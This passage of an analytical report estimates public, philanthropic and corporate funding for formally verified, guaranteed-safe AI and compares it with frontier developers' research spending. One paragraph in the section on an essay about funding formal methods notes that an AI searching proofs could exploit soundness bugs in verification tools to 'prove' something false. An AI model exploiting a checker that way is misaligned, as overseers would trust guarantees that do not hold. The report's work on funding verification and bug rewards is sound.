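In *Provable Security*, a presentation on the draft strategy, Shull (2026) counts more than 20 successful transfers to military acquisition programmes. He also lists obstacles: too few people with the skills, a belief that proofs cost too much and take too long, difficulty fitting the tools into normal development, and no policy that rewards their use. He cites a 2025 assessment of one product, which found that formal methods had improved its cost, quality and schedule. That result would be important if it held more widely, but he gives no figures,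 and his office is trying to encourage adoption.

The draft strategy sets out five levels of assurance, which would let contractors start with something easier than a full proof. At the first level, a tool automatically extracts a description of the system's architecture. The third requires a certificate of memory safety, and the fifth requires full specifications with proofs of security against defined threats. The Pentagon could write a level into a contract and pay for more assurance only where a system needs it.

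Pilot projects running from 2025 to 2028 should provide better evidence of how much money, time and expertise it takes to use formal methods on equipment already in service. Each lasts about two years, and DARPA shares the cost with one of the armed services, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*. HACMS could not measure this well, since many of its engineers had invented the tools.

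Interest in using these methods to contain AI is growing elsewhere in the US government. In its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory asks experts which system designs could withstand AI failures in critical infrastructure, and suggests that formal methods might set guaranteed limits on unpredictable AI agents. This is only a workshop agenda so far, but a funded programme on that question would belong in at least the middle count, and in the narrow count if it modelled the infrastructure.

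### Other public money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds smaller academic projects. Its Formal Methods in the Field programme pairs verification researchers with specialists in other areas of computing, and has offered grants of up to $750,000. Most of that work belongs in the wide count. Another NSF programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, is closer to the subject. In 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million for its first projects, including money from two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme also covers evidence of safety other than proofs, so only some of the money belongs in the middle count. Any total of public and philanthropic funding should include the donors' share only once.

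The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research, launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners. The project offered grants of up to £1 million for research on many ways of keeping AI systems under human control, from mathematical theory to experiments on existing models. A grant for verifying an AI system's actions would count as funding for guaranteed-safe AI, but much of the rest is general AI safety research, which would not.

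Even the largest of these sums is modest compared with an ordinary award for AI research. In June 2026, AI labs at Oxford and University College London received £60 million of UK funding (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*). That is about the same as the total announced budget of Safeguarded AI, so ARIA's programme is substantial by the standards of British public research. Saran presents the award as an admission that the UK cannot compete with large technology companies on cash and computing alone.

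## Philanthropic grants and private capital for provable safety

Philanthropic funders gave more than $500 million for AI safety in 2025, at least six times what the Oxford and UCL labs received. Funders usually report grants by cause rather than method, so it is hard to tell how much of this paid for formal verification. Venture investors have also put large sums into companies whose AI writes proofs, but they invest for profit, and the proofs may have nothing to do with safety.

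### What donors give to AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures, many of them estimates, for the main donors. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a public grants platform.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
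| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Four other funders | None listed | $166 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |

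Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's figure for it includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which may not involve AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The Future of Life Institute, which is not in the table, gave another $7 million. The total for 2025 is between about $515 million and $573 million, depending on which Coefficient figure is used. This includes some double counting because a few donors give through one another.

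Most of these sums, like ARIA's awards, are commitments rather than yearly spending. For example, Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years.

Donors expect to give more than three times as much in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025, and says staff time is now the main limit on its work. If formal verification gets little of this money, a general shortage of donations is probably not the reason.

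### The share for provable safety

Manifund gives no total for formal methods, so their share of donors' AI safety money is unknown. Working it out would mean classifying more than 500 grants from 2025 by purpose. One per cent of donors' AI safety money is between $5 million and $6 million, slightly more than ARIA offers a single cybersecurity team. Donors would have to spend a little over 4% of it on provable safety to match the $23 million a year that Safeguarded AI averages.

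The answer depends mostly on the largest donors. Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $24 million in 2025. Even if all of it had paid for proofs, that would be less than 5% of the total. The real figure must be lower, since the Future of Life Institute's three largest grants, for example, went to a centre for AI risk management, an association for safe and ethical AI, and a media company. Its other five grants came to only $1.8 million.

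The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a more likely source, because its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, lists safety specifications for AI among his priorities. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the fund's 2025 money, roughly $30 million, went to AI. The analysis sorts 89 recommended organisations by cause, based on their websites, so a group that proves theorems about AI controllers and one that lobbies for AI regulation would both count as AI.

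Searching grant lists for the word "verification" is also unreliable because its meaning depends on the funder's purpose. Some funders use it for checking that countries comply with an AI treaty, for instance by tracking computer chips, which involves no mathematical proof.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF programme | Part of $10.9 million | 2023 | Partly in the middle count |
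| Undisclosed | A writer working on strategy for AI security through formal methods | Undisclosed | 2025 | Middle count |
| Several donors and companies, including Schmidt Sciences | The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | Part of more than £27 million | From 2025 | Only its grants for verifying AI |
| Coefficient Giving | An institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up | $10 million | 2026 | No count yet |
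| Coefficient Giving | Resolution, a new alignment research organisation | $160 million | 2026 | No count yet |

Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, wants to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation about it. Some of the mathematicians may well write world models or specifications, but others could work on AI safety without formal verification, for example by studying how neural networks learn.

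Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, makes a much bigger difference to the total. Its grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has ever made for AI safety, about twice the whole announced budget of Safeguarded AI. The grant is for "rigorous alignment research", which may include mathematical theory, but a theorem about an idealised AI is different from a machine-checked proof about a real one. Counting the whole grant as funding for guaranteed-safe AI would make philanthropy look like the field's main source of money.

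The OpenAI Foundation could become a large funder of formal methods. It is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends partly on a frontier developer's success. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the foundation's plans for a programme on AI resilience. The foundation advertised for someone to lead the programme's work on formal methods (*Program Director, Formal Methods*). Manifund found the post listed in September 2026 but later removed, which could mean the foundation had filled or dropped it.

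In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but it had not named the recipients by 1 November. The programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. If formal methods received 5% of the $250 million that Manifund expects for 2026, they would get $12.5 million, more than half of Safeguarded AI's average annual spending.

Smaller funders have been more explicit. Foresight Institute's *Security Technologies for Securing AI Systems* invites proposals for the formal verification of critical infrastructure. But Foresight typically offered only $30,000 to $100,000 per project in its latest call, which closed in October 2026 and concentrated on other topics. A grant of that size might pay for a prototype, but not for anything on the scale of seL4, which took more than 20 person-years.

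### What to fund, according to one researcher

Several philanthropic organisations have asked a formal-methods researcher how to spend money on the field. The researcher replied in *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 essay about cybersecurity. It predicts that AI will soon let a teenager with a few hundred dollars carry out attacks that only a nation state could have managed in 2018. The researcher expects many defenders to react slowly because, for example, makers of medical devices face regulation when they update software, and some operators cannot shut down their systems for repairs. AI that writes proofs could help secure important software before the attacks come. The researcher presents this as a way to reduce a short-term danger and doesn't claim that it would make AI safe in general.

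The author advises against paying a few San Francisco companies to generate verified Lean replacements for popular open-source programs. Many of these programs' requirements exist only in old emails, bug reports and users' habits. Suppose a bank's payment software holds large transfers overnight because two managers agreed to it years ago. A verified replacement could meet its specification and still drop the delay. Finding out what people need from a program and checking that the specification matches may therefore take more work than the proof.

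The author also thinks it would be a mistake to hire only from places such as Oxford and MIT. Banks, hospitals and power companies in Morocco, India and Mexico will face the same attacks, and they need people nearby who can help. Most of the essay's seven proposals would train experts or put them to work on real systems:

- an international fellowship with sites on several continents, whose members would take their skills home;
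- a short school to teach formal-methods researchers about AI agents and AI safety;
- a two- to three-month online course for software engineers, which would also teach them to recognise worthless proofs;
- a competition to build secure sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted programs, with a leaderboard to attract AI companies;
- verification engineers who would go to companies and cities and secure systems already in use;
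- libraries of specifications that many programs could share;
- rewards for finding soundness bugs, which are flaws that let a verification tool accept a false claim.

The case for the last proposal is particularly good. The author used a frontier model to attack five verification tools and found confirmed soundness bugs in four of them, including Rocq. An AI searching through millions of possible proofs could hit such a bug by accident, or exploit it deliberately, and "prove" something false. The essay doesn't say whether the bugs were in the tools' small trusted cores, where they would matter most, or in the larger programs around them. A reward scheme would help to find out and would probably cost little compared with the other proposals.

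The essay also recommends changing which tools researchers build. Proofs have always been laborious, so much research has gone into limited kinds of logic that a computer can settle automatically. The author expects AI to make proofs easy to produce even when no automatic method exists, and would therefore stop funding new work on these limited logics. The money would go instead to tools such as verified compilers for every programming language, methods for proving properties of a distributed system as it actually runs, and programs that check the proof checkers.

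Some specialists replied that the essay exaggerates the difficulty of writing specifications. One pointed out that specifying a secure sandbox doesn't require a full description of the Linux operating system, only a rule that no program inside can write to a file outside. HACMS supports this view, since its teams proved a few security properties and left most of the software unverified. The same commenter conceded that nobody has released a complete machine-readable model of any hardware now in production, so even a simple specification depends on assumptions about the machine.

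Adam Chlipala, one of the computer scientists the essay suggests as possible leaders, expects AI to rewrite old systems altogether. His example is the control software of a nuclear power plant, which engineers designed decades ago and whose requirements few people now fully understand. Instead of reconstructing those requirements, AI could redesign the whole plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. This would avoid some of the old details, but someone would still have to define "safely" for a nuclear plant. Building a new plant would also take too long for a funder worried about attacks in the next year or two.

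Chlipala's advice on training is more useful to a donor now. He bets that individual American university groups produce more well-trained people for this work than all AI safety fellowships combined, though he allows that more investment could change that. He invites funders to contact him, and the essay's author helped create a fellowship and would like to run the reward scheme, so each has a stake in the advice. Both consider universities valuable, and a donor could reasonably support existing groups before setting up a new fellowship.

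Following the essay's advice would mainly increase the middle count, because the essay is about securing software and none of the seven proposals would fund a world model of a power grid or a supply chain. If philanthropic funders follow ARIA towards cybersecurity, the research closest to the original framework could stay small even while funding for formal methods grows quickly.

### Companies that sell AI provers and verified code

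Harmonic, a company that makes an AI prover called Aristotle, raised $120 million from investors in late 2025. The round was larger than either Safeguarded AI's announced budget of about $80 million or the six-year cost of HACMS. It also equaled more than a fifth of what philanthropic funders gave to all AI safety that year. If the money lasted three years, Harmonic would spend $40 million a year, nearly twice Safeguarded AI's average.

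*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* names Axiom, Math Inc, Theorem, Reasonable, Atalanta and Sequent as companies that compete with Harmonic or do related work. It describes the group as keener on AI than older organisations such as Galois, but possibly less experienced.

Investors expect a return, so this money doesn't qualify for the narrow or middle count on the basis of purpose. A supporter could answer that the tools matter more than the purpose, because someone who wants to verify an AI controller can use a better prover regardless of why an investor funded it. The essay proposes teaching engineers to use Aristotle and other commercial provers on real software, and ARIA's revised plan also assumes that AI will do most of the proving.

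However, a prover that is good at mathematics may be less useful for security. As the essay explains, mathematicians tend to want deep, general proofs that rest on few assumptions, while security proofs are usually shallower and much more specific, and may need many assumptions. For example, a proof that a web browser never leaks a password depends on facts about the programming language, the operating system and perhaps the processor. A company could become excellent at proving mathematical theorems without collecting the models and specifications that security proofs need.

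Some of these companies work on problems closer to safety. Atalanta and Reasonable are trying to find out what existing software is supposed to do, the problem described as so hard in the essay. Theorem has joined Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, on a project called SFBench. ARIA funds it as one of 15 small projects in Dalrymple's research area, Mathematics for Safe AI. These projects are outside ARIA's main programme in that area and receive up to £500,000 each. SFBench belongs in the middle count because of ARIA's purpose, but that doesn't justify including the rest of Theorem's funding or the more than $70 million over two years that Coefficient Giving staff recommended for Redwood's general safety research.

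By the end of 2025, Harmonic was also showing interest in verified programs and hardware, which could bring some of its spending into the middle count. Financial companies may well buy verified code before power companies do, because a bug can cost them money immediately. Their demand would improve the tools but give companies little reason to build world models for other industries. For now, most venture money in this area seems to fund tools that guaranteed-safe AI also uses, but not safety research.

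Philanthropic investment makes the classification harder. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving now invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit if the companies succeed. The malaria charity says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. If Coefficient bought shares in a verification company to make AI safer, its investment would belong in the middle count, but money from ordinary investors in the same funding round would count only if the company spent it on security.

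### Nvidia's pledge of computing

In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing over five years for AI safety and security research in the UK. At $50 million a year, the pledge is worth more than twice Safeguarded AI's average annual spending and nearly a tenth of what philanthropic funders gave to AI safety worldwide in 2025. But it is a poor measure of funding for guaranteed-safe AI.

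Nvidia's $250 million pledge to UK AI safety research consists of access to computers, not cash. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that the company had yet to choose providers or agree commercial terms. The computers will belong to Nvidia's British cloud partners and use Nvidia chips, so the pledge also supports the company's business. The $250 million is an estimate of the access's value and may exceed what researchers would have paid for the same computing elsewhere.

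Most of the computing will go to the wider UK safety community. The rest is for Imperial College London and two research groups, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by Oxford and UCL. The planned research covers secure AI agents, the security of open models and defence against threats. Teams could use formal verification for any of these, but Nvidia hasn't reserved any computing for it. The pledge therefore belongs in none of the three counts until a project uses some of the computing for proofs.

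Free computing could still be valuable to a verification team. ARIA's cybersecurity teams may spend roughly half of a typical award on computing, so a team that got it from Nvidia could use much more of its grant to hire people. The benefit would be smaller for a group that mainly needs experts to write specifications, because free computing doesn't cover their salaries.

Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups working in areas such as biology, quantum computing and forecasting infrastructure risks (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). These investments are separate from the computing pledge and shouldn't be counted as funding for AI safety, let alone for formal verification.

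## What frontier developers spend, and the size of the gap

Nvidia has pledged British safety researchers computing worth $50 million a year. Anthropic spent about twice that on computing every day in the third quarter of 2026. Outsiders used to piece such figures together from leaks. In 2026, however, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, published prospectuses, the documents a company issues before it sells shares to the public.

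Each figure below is filed, reported or estimated. Filed figures come from a company's prospectus or the accounts it gave a regulator, even if a news outlet relayed them. Reported figures come from journalists who saw documents or spoke to insiders. Estimated figures are calculated from incomplete evidence.

### Computing for research and for customers

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to a filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third quarter alone cost almost $10 billion. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts that at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023.

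Two other figures from Anthropic's filings are consistent with this. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computing took 58% of third-quarter revenue, and *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) gives that revenue as $17 billion, so computing cost $9.9 billion. At fourfold annual growth, any ratio between Anthropic's spending and a public programme's goes out of date within months.

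Anthropic's IPO filing shows how its compute spending divides between research and serving customers, which is usually the hardest figure for outsiders to get. Most of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If all the rest went to research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research compute in six months, or $12 billion a year (estimated from the filing).

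Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending, starting from press reports that the company expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. Training models cost $4.1 billion, all of which Epoch treats as research compute. A reported gross margin of 40% means that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion paid for staff and everything else.

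Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative, and they look a little low. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion for 2025 (filed), about 8% more than Epoch's two computing figures combined. It also gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which imply total costs of about $12.6 billion. That would leave more than $5 billion for staff and everything else, rather than $2.9 billion. Pay in shares could explain part of the difference if the earlier projections left some of it out.

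OpenAI spends more, but the evidence for its spending is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on computing for customers in 2024. Another Epoch AI article gives a projection of about $9 billion for research compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 total of around $17 billion, about half of it for research.

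Headlines about losses are a poor guide to what frontier developers spend. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting change in the value of financing instruments such as convertible notes. Its operating loss was only $693 million. Rubio-Licht attributes the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss largely to computing costs, which is hard to reconcile with a computing bill well below revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, even calls the company profitable, because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

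### How little goes on final training runs

Developing a model costs more than the final training run that produces the released version, though people often quote the cost of that run as the cost of development. Beforehand, the developer also runs many smaller experiments, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024. Press reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted the $1 billion as $2 billion of actual spending. Assuming three years would have raised the total to $6 billion. The figures also include a forecast for the last quarter, because the underlying documents date from September 2024.

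Epoch then estimated what the final runs cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it had evidence about the computers that OpenAI used: somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle give

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 = $346 million.

For most other models, Epoch started from the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the conversion as

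cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose it took 2 × 10²⁵, on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilisation (the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice) of 25%. The run would take about 22.5 million chip-hours and cost about $45 million at $2 per chip-hour.

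OpenAI's final training runs together cost an estimated $500 million or so, about 9.6% of its spending on research compute. Denain and Wu made the same estimate for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their research compute spending before selling shares. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Three companies are too few to explain the differences, but all three spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released.

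A single training run therefore costs roughly a tenth of a developer's research budget. That cost is closer to what a follower might spend, because someone who already knows which ideas worked can skip most of the experiments. ARIA relied on a version of this reasoning when it planned to retrain copies of an existing frontier model.

The gap isn't confined to the largest developers. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, six times Safeguarded AI's yearly average, and Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $216 million, nine times the average.

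### Data centres and chips

OpenAI rented almost all its computing from cloud companies in 2024, so its bill was already a yearly cost. Google, Meta and SpaceX build their own data centres, and their capital expenditure is much harder to compare with a research programme's spending.

SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 (filed), according to a table by the investor Tunguz. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives $7.72 billion for the first quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that it had reached $16.4 billion by the third quarter (filed). If the assets bought in 2025 last four years, they cost about $3.2 billion a year.

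Some of those data centres serve other developers. SpaceX's AI revenue now includes computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing, according to SpaceX's prospectus (cited in Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026). Adding SpaceX's capital expenditure to Anthropic's computing bill therefore counts many of the same chips twice.

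Running costs give a safer upper limit on xAI's research spending. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion, so it cost about $9.6 billion to run (calculated from filed figures). That total includes the social network X, so xAI's research must have cost less, perhaps much less.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital expenditure for 2025 in its filings, and Meta reported about $72 billion in its own. These sums also pay for search, advertising, social networks and, in Google's case, computers it rents to other companies. The largest cloud and internet companies together expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and part of that goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems.

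Frontier research uses a small part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the total for research, training and serving customers combined. Dividing Google's or Meta's capital expenditure by ARIA's budget would therefore give a large ratio, but a poor measure of the gap in research spending. Neither company publishes how much of its capital expenditure goes to research, so both are better left out of the calculation, even though Google is clearly one of the largest spenders on frontier research.

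Comparisons based on future commitments are even more misleading. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030 (filed). The spending before the end of 2030 averages more than $100 billion a year, several times Anthropic's present rate. The $895 billion is about 11,000 times Safeguarded AI's announced budget of about $80 million, but Anthropic may take decades to spend that money, while Safeguarded AI lasts three and a half years.

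### Staff and shares

OpenAI's share-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. That is about $25 million a day, more than the $23 million Safeguarded AI averages in a year.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. At that average, Safeguarded AI's yearly budget would cover share-based pay for about 15 people, but not their salaries. A few very large packages can pull the average far above what most employees receive. At the extreme, the New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, which is three times Safeguarded AI's entire announced budget.

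One of ARIA's smallest awards, by contrast, gave an individual £51,560 (about $70,000) for a year's research. This isn't a typical salary, because the person may have had other income and most of ARIA's money goes to teams. But someone who could work in frontier development instead would have to give up a lot of pay to take such a grant. The eight teams in ARIA's cybersecurity projects probably employ 16 to 32 people in total, less than 1% of OpenAI's headcount.

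Anthropic's staff costs are less clear. Its revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $8.9 billion went to computing. The remaining amount, about $8 billion as calculated from filed figures, is an upper limit on what it paid its staff, because it also covers sales, offices and other expenses.

The two Chinese companies list staff costs separately in their filings. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of that year. Research compute cost each company between two and a half and three times as much as staff, though AI salaries are probably lower in China. ARIA's cybersecurity teams may spend about half of a typical award on computing, which makes them closer to an ordinary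 university group than to these companies.

OpenAI's accounts combine the two kinds of cost. The company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025 (reported), according to leaked accounts described by TechSpot, a technology news site. People familiar with the matter confirmed the 2025 figure to the Financial Times, which put OpenAI's total costs that year at more than $34 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Subtracting the projected $9 billion of research compute from the 2025 figure leaves about $10 billion for researchers' pay, their shares and any computing beyond the projection.

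| Developer | Period | What the money paid for | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | All research and development | $19.2 billion | Reported |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Research compute | $9 billion | Estimated |
| OpenAI | 2026 | All computing | $50 billion | Estimated |
| OpenAI | First quarter of 2026 | Share-based pay | $2.3 billion | Reported |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Research compute | $4.1 billion | Estimated |
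| Anthropic | 2025 | Computing for customers | $2.7 billion | Estimated |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion | Estimated |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | All computing | $8.9 billion | Filed |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | All computing | $9.9 billion | Filed |
| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | Capital expenditure | $91 billion | Filed |
| Meta | 2025 | Capital expenditure | $72 billion | Filed |
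| SpaceX's AI business | 2025 | Capital expenditure | $12.7 billion | Filed |
| SpaceX's AI business | Third quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure | $16.4 billion | Filed |

### One programme against one developer

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme costs an average of £16.9 million a year over three and a half years, or $22.8 million at $1.35 to the pound. An exchange rate of $1.25 or $1.45 would change the dollar figure by 7%, far less than the uncertainty about what developers spend.

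OpenAI's research and development in 2025 is the closest match on the other side, because it covers a year of research compute and research staff and leaves out the cost of serving customers:

$19,180 million ÷ $22.8 million ≈ 840.

OpenAI spent about 840 times as much on research in 2025 as Safeguarded AI spends in an average year, which means it spent the equivalent of ARIA's three-and-a-half-year budget for the program roughly every 36 hours.

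Anthropic's $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for staff and other costs total $7 billion, or about 310 times Safeguarded AI's average. Research compute alone is 180 times that average. The 310 figure is too high in one respect, because the $2.9 billion includes pay for people who do no research, such as sales staff. But the later figures from the prospectus suggest that Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's total costs was too low, which would make the ratio too low.

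These figures are for 2025, and the gap has since grown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on research compute alone at a rate of $12 billion a year, more than 500 times Safeguarded AI's average annual spending. ARIA's spending on the programme has also been rising, because the programme started slowly and has new cybersecurity projects to pay for. If the programme spent twice its average in 2026, Anthropic would still be spending about 260 times as much on research compute, up from 180 times in 2025.

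### The same comparison for the three counts

ARIA isn't the only funder, so the fairer comparison is with total funding under the narrow, middle or wide count. Nobody publishes yearly totals for these counts, so the ranges below are rough estimates from the programmes and companies already described.

The low figure for the narrow count is $11 million a year, which is the £27.5 million of Safeguarded AI's published sums that clearly belongs in the count, spread over three and a half years. The high figure is $27 million a year. It adds all of the £18 million for tools, spread over the same period, and £7 million for the 14 projects other than SFBench in Dalrymple's research area. The £7 million assumes that each project received the maximum grant, belonged in the narrow count and spent everything in one year. Work at organisations such as LawZero could raise the high figure if someone separated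 that work from the rest of their budgets.

For the middle count, the low figure is simply Safeguarded AI's $23 million. The high figure is about $110 million and makes generous assumptions:

- $36 million for ARIA, using all £67.5 million of the programme's published sums and all 15 small projects;
- $36 million for two DARPA programmes, ANSR and PROVERS, as if each cost as much as HACMS did in an average year and all of it qualified;
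- $11 million for the NSF's first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, as if the recipients spent it in one year;
- $28 million from philanthropic funders, or 5% of what they gave to AI safety in 2025.

The wide count's low figure of $100 million is the sum of Safeguarded AI's budget, the two DARPA programmes and $40 million a year from Harmonic. The high figure of $390 million is the middle count's high figure plus an assumed $40 million a year each for Harmonic and six similar companies. Even the high figure is probably too low, because it leaves out most academic research and whatever chipmakers and cloud companies spend on verifying their own products.

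Each ratio in the table divides one developer's research spending in 2025 by the yearly funding for a count.

| Count | Yearly funding | Anthropic ($7 billion) | OpenAI ($19.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $11 million to $27 million | 260 to 660 | 710 to 1,800 |
| Middle | $23 million to $110 million | 64 to 310 | 170 to 840 |
| Wide | $100 million to $390 million | 18 to 70 | 49 to 190 |

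The choice of count affects the ratio most. Using the wide count instead of the narrow one shrinks the ratio by a factor of 9 to 14, while switching from OpenAI to Anthropic shrinks it by a factor of less than three. Two people who accept the same accounts could therefore disagree tenfold about the size of the gap if only one of them counts AI provers and verified compilers as progress towards guaranteed-safe AI.

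The middle count seems the most useful for judging public policy, since it includes what ARIA now pays for and leaves out most work with no connection to AI safety. On that count, a single developer spends between 64 and 840 times as much on research as all the funders together. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much DARPA and philanthropic funders give, but no plausible correction to the funders' totals would bring the ratio close to one. Anthropic's 2025 research spending was more than 12 times what philanthropic funders gave to AI safety that year for all purposes.

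### What developers spend on safety

Frontier developers also do safety work, although the comparison so far treats frontier research and safety research as separate. How much they spend on it is largely unknown. It can't be worked out from a split of their spending between research and serving customers, because the research figure includes safety work.

Safety spending is also hard to define. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons makes it safer, but also makes companies more willing to buy it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is more clearly safety work, but some of the same tests also measure how capable the model is. An estimate that included all such work would be much larger than one that included only research with no commercial use.

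Public promises haven't settled the matter. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything like that share, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. As a rough indication of scale, a fifth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have been worth about $1 billion, or 44 times Safeguarded AI's yearly average. (The promise covered only computing secured by mid-2023, which was probably worth less.)

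Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty doesn't require it to spend any set amount on safety. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would do, but it is weak support for assuming that safety gets a large share of the company's spending.

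Anthropic would match Safeguarded AI's average yearly funding by spending 0.6% of its 2025 research compute on safety, and OpenAI by spending 0.12% of its research and development budget. It would be surprising if either company spent so little, so developers very probably put more money into AI safety than ARIA does, and quite possibly more than all the funders in the middle count.

Most of this work, like other general AI safety research, falls outside all three counts, so it barely changes the ratios. If a tenth of OpenAI's research in 2025 concerned safety, leaving that out would lower the ratio to Safeguarded AI from 840 to about 760. But the 840-to-1 ratio compares OpenAI's research with only one approach to safety, so it shouldn't be quoted as the gap between making AI powerful and making it safe.

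### Formal reasoning on both sides

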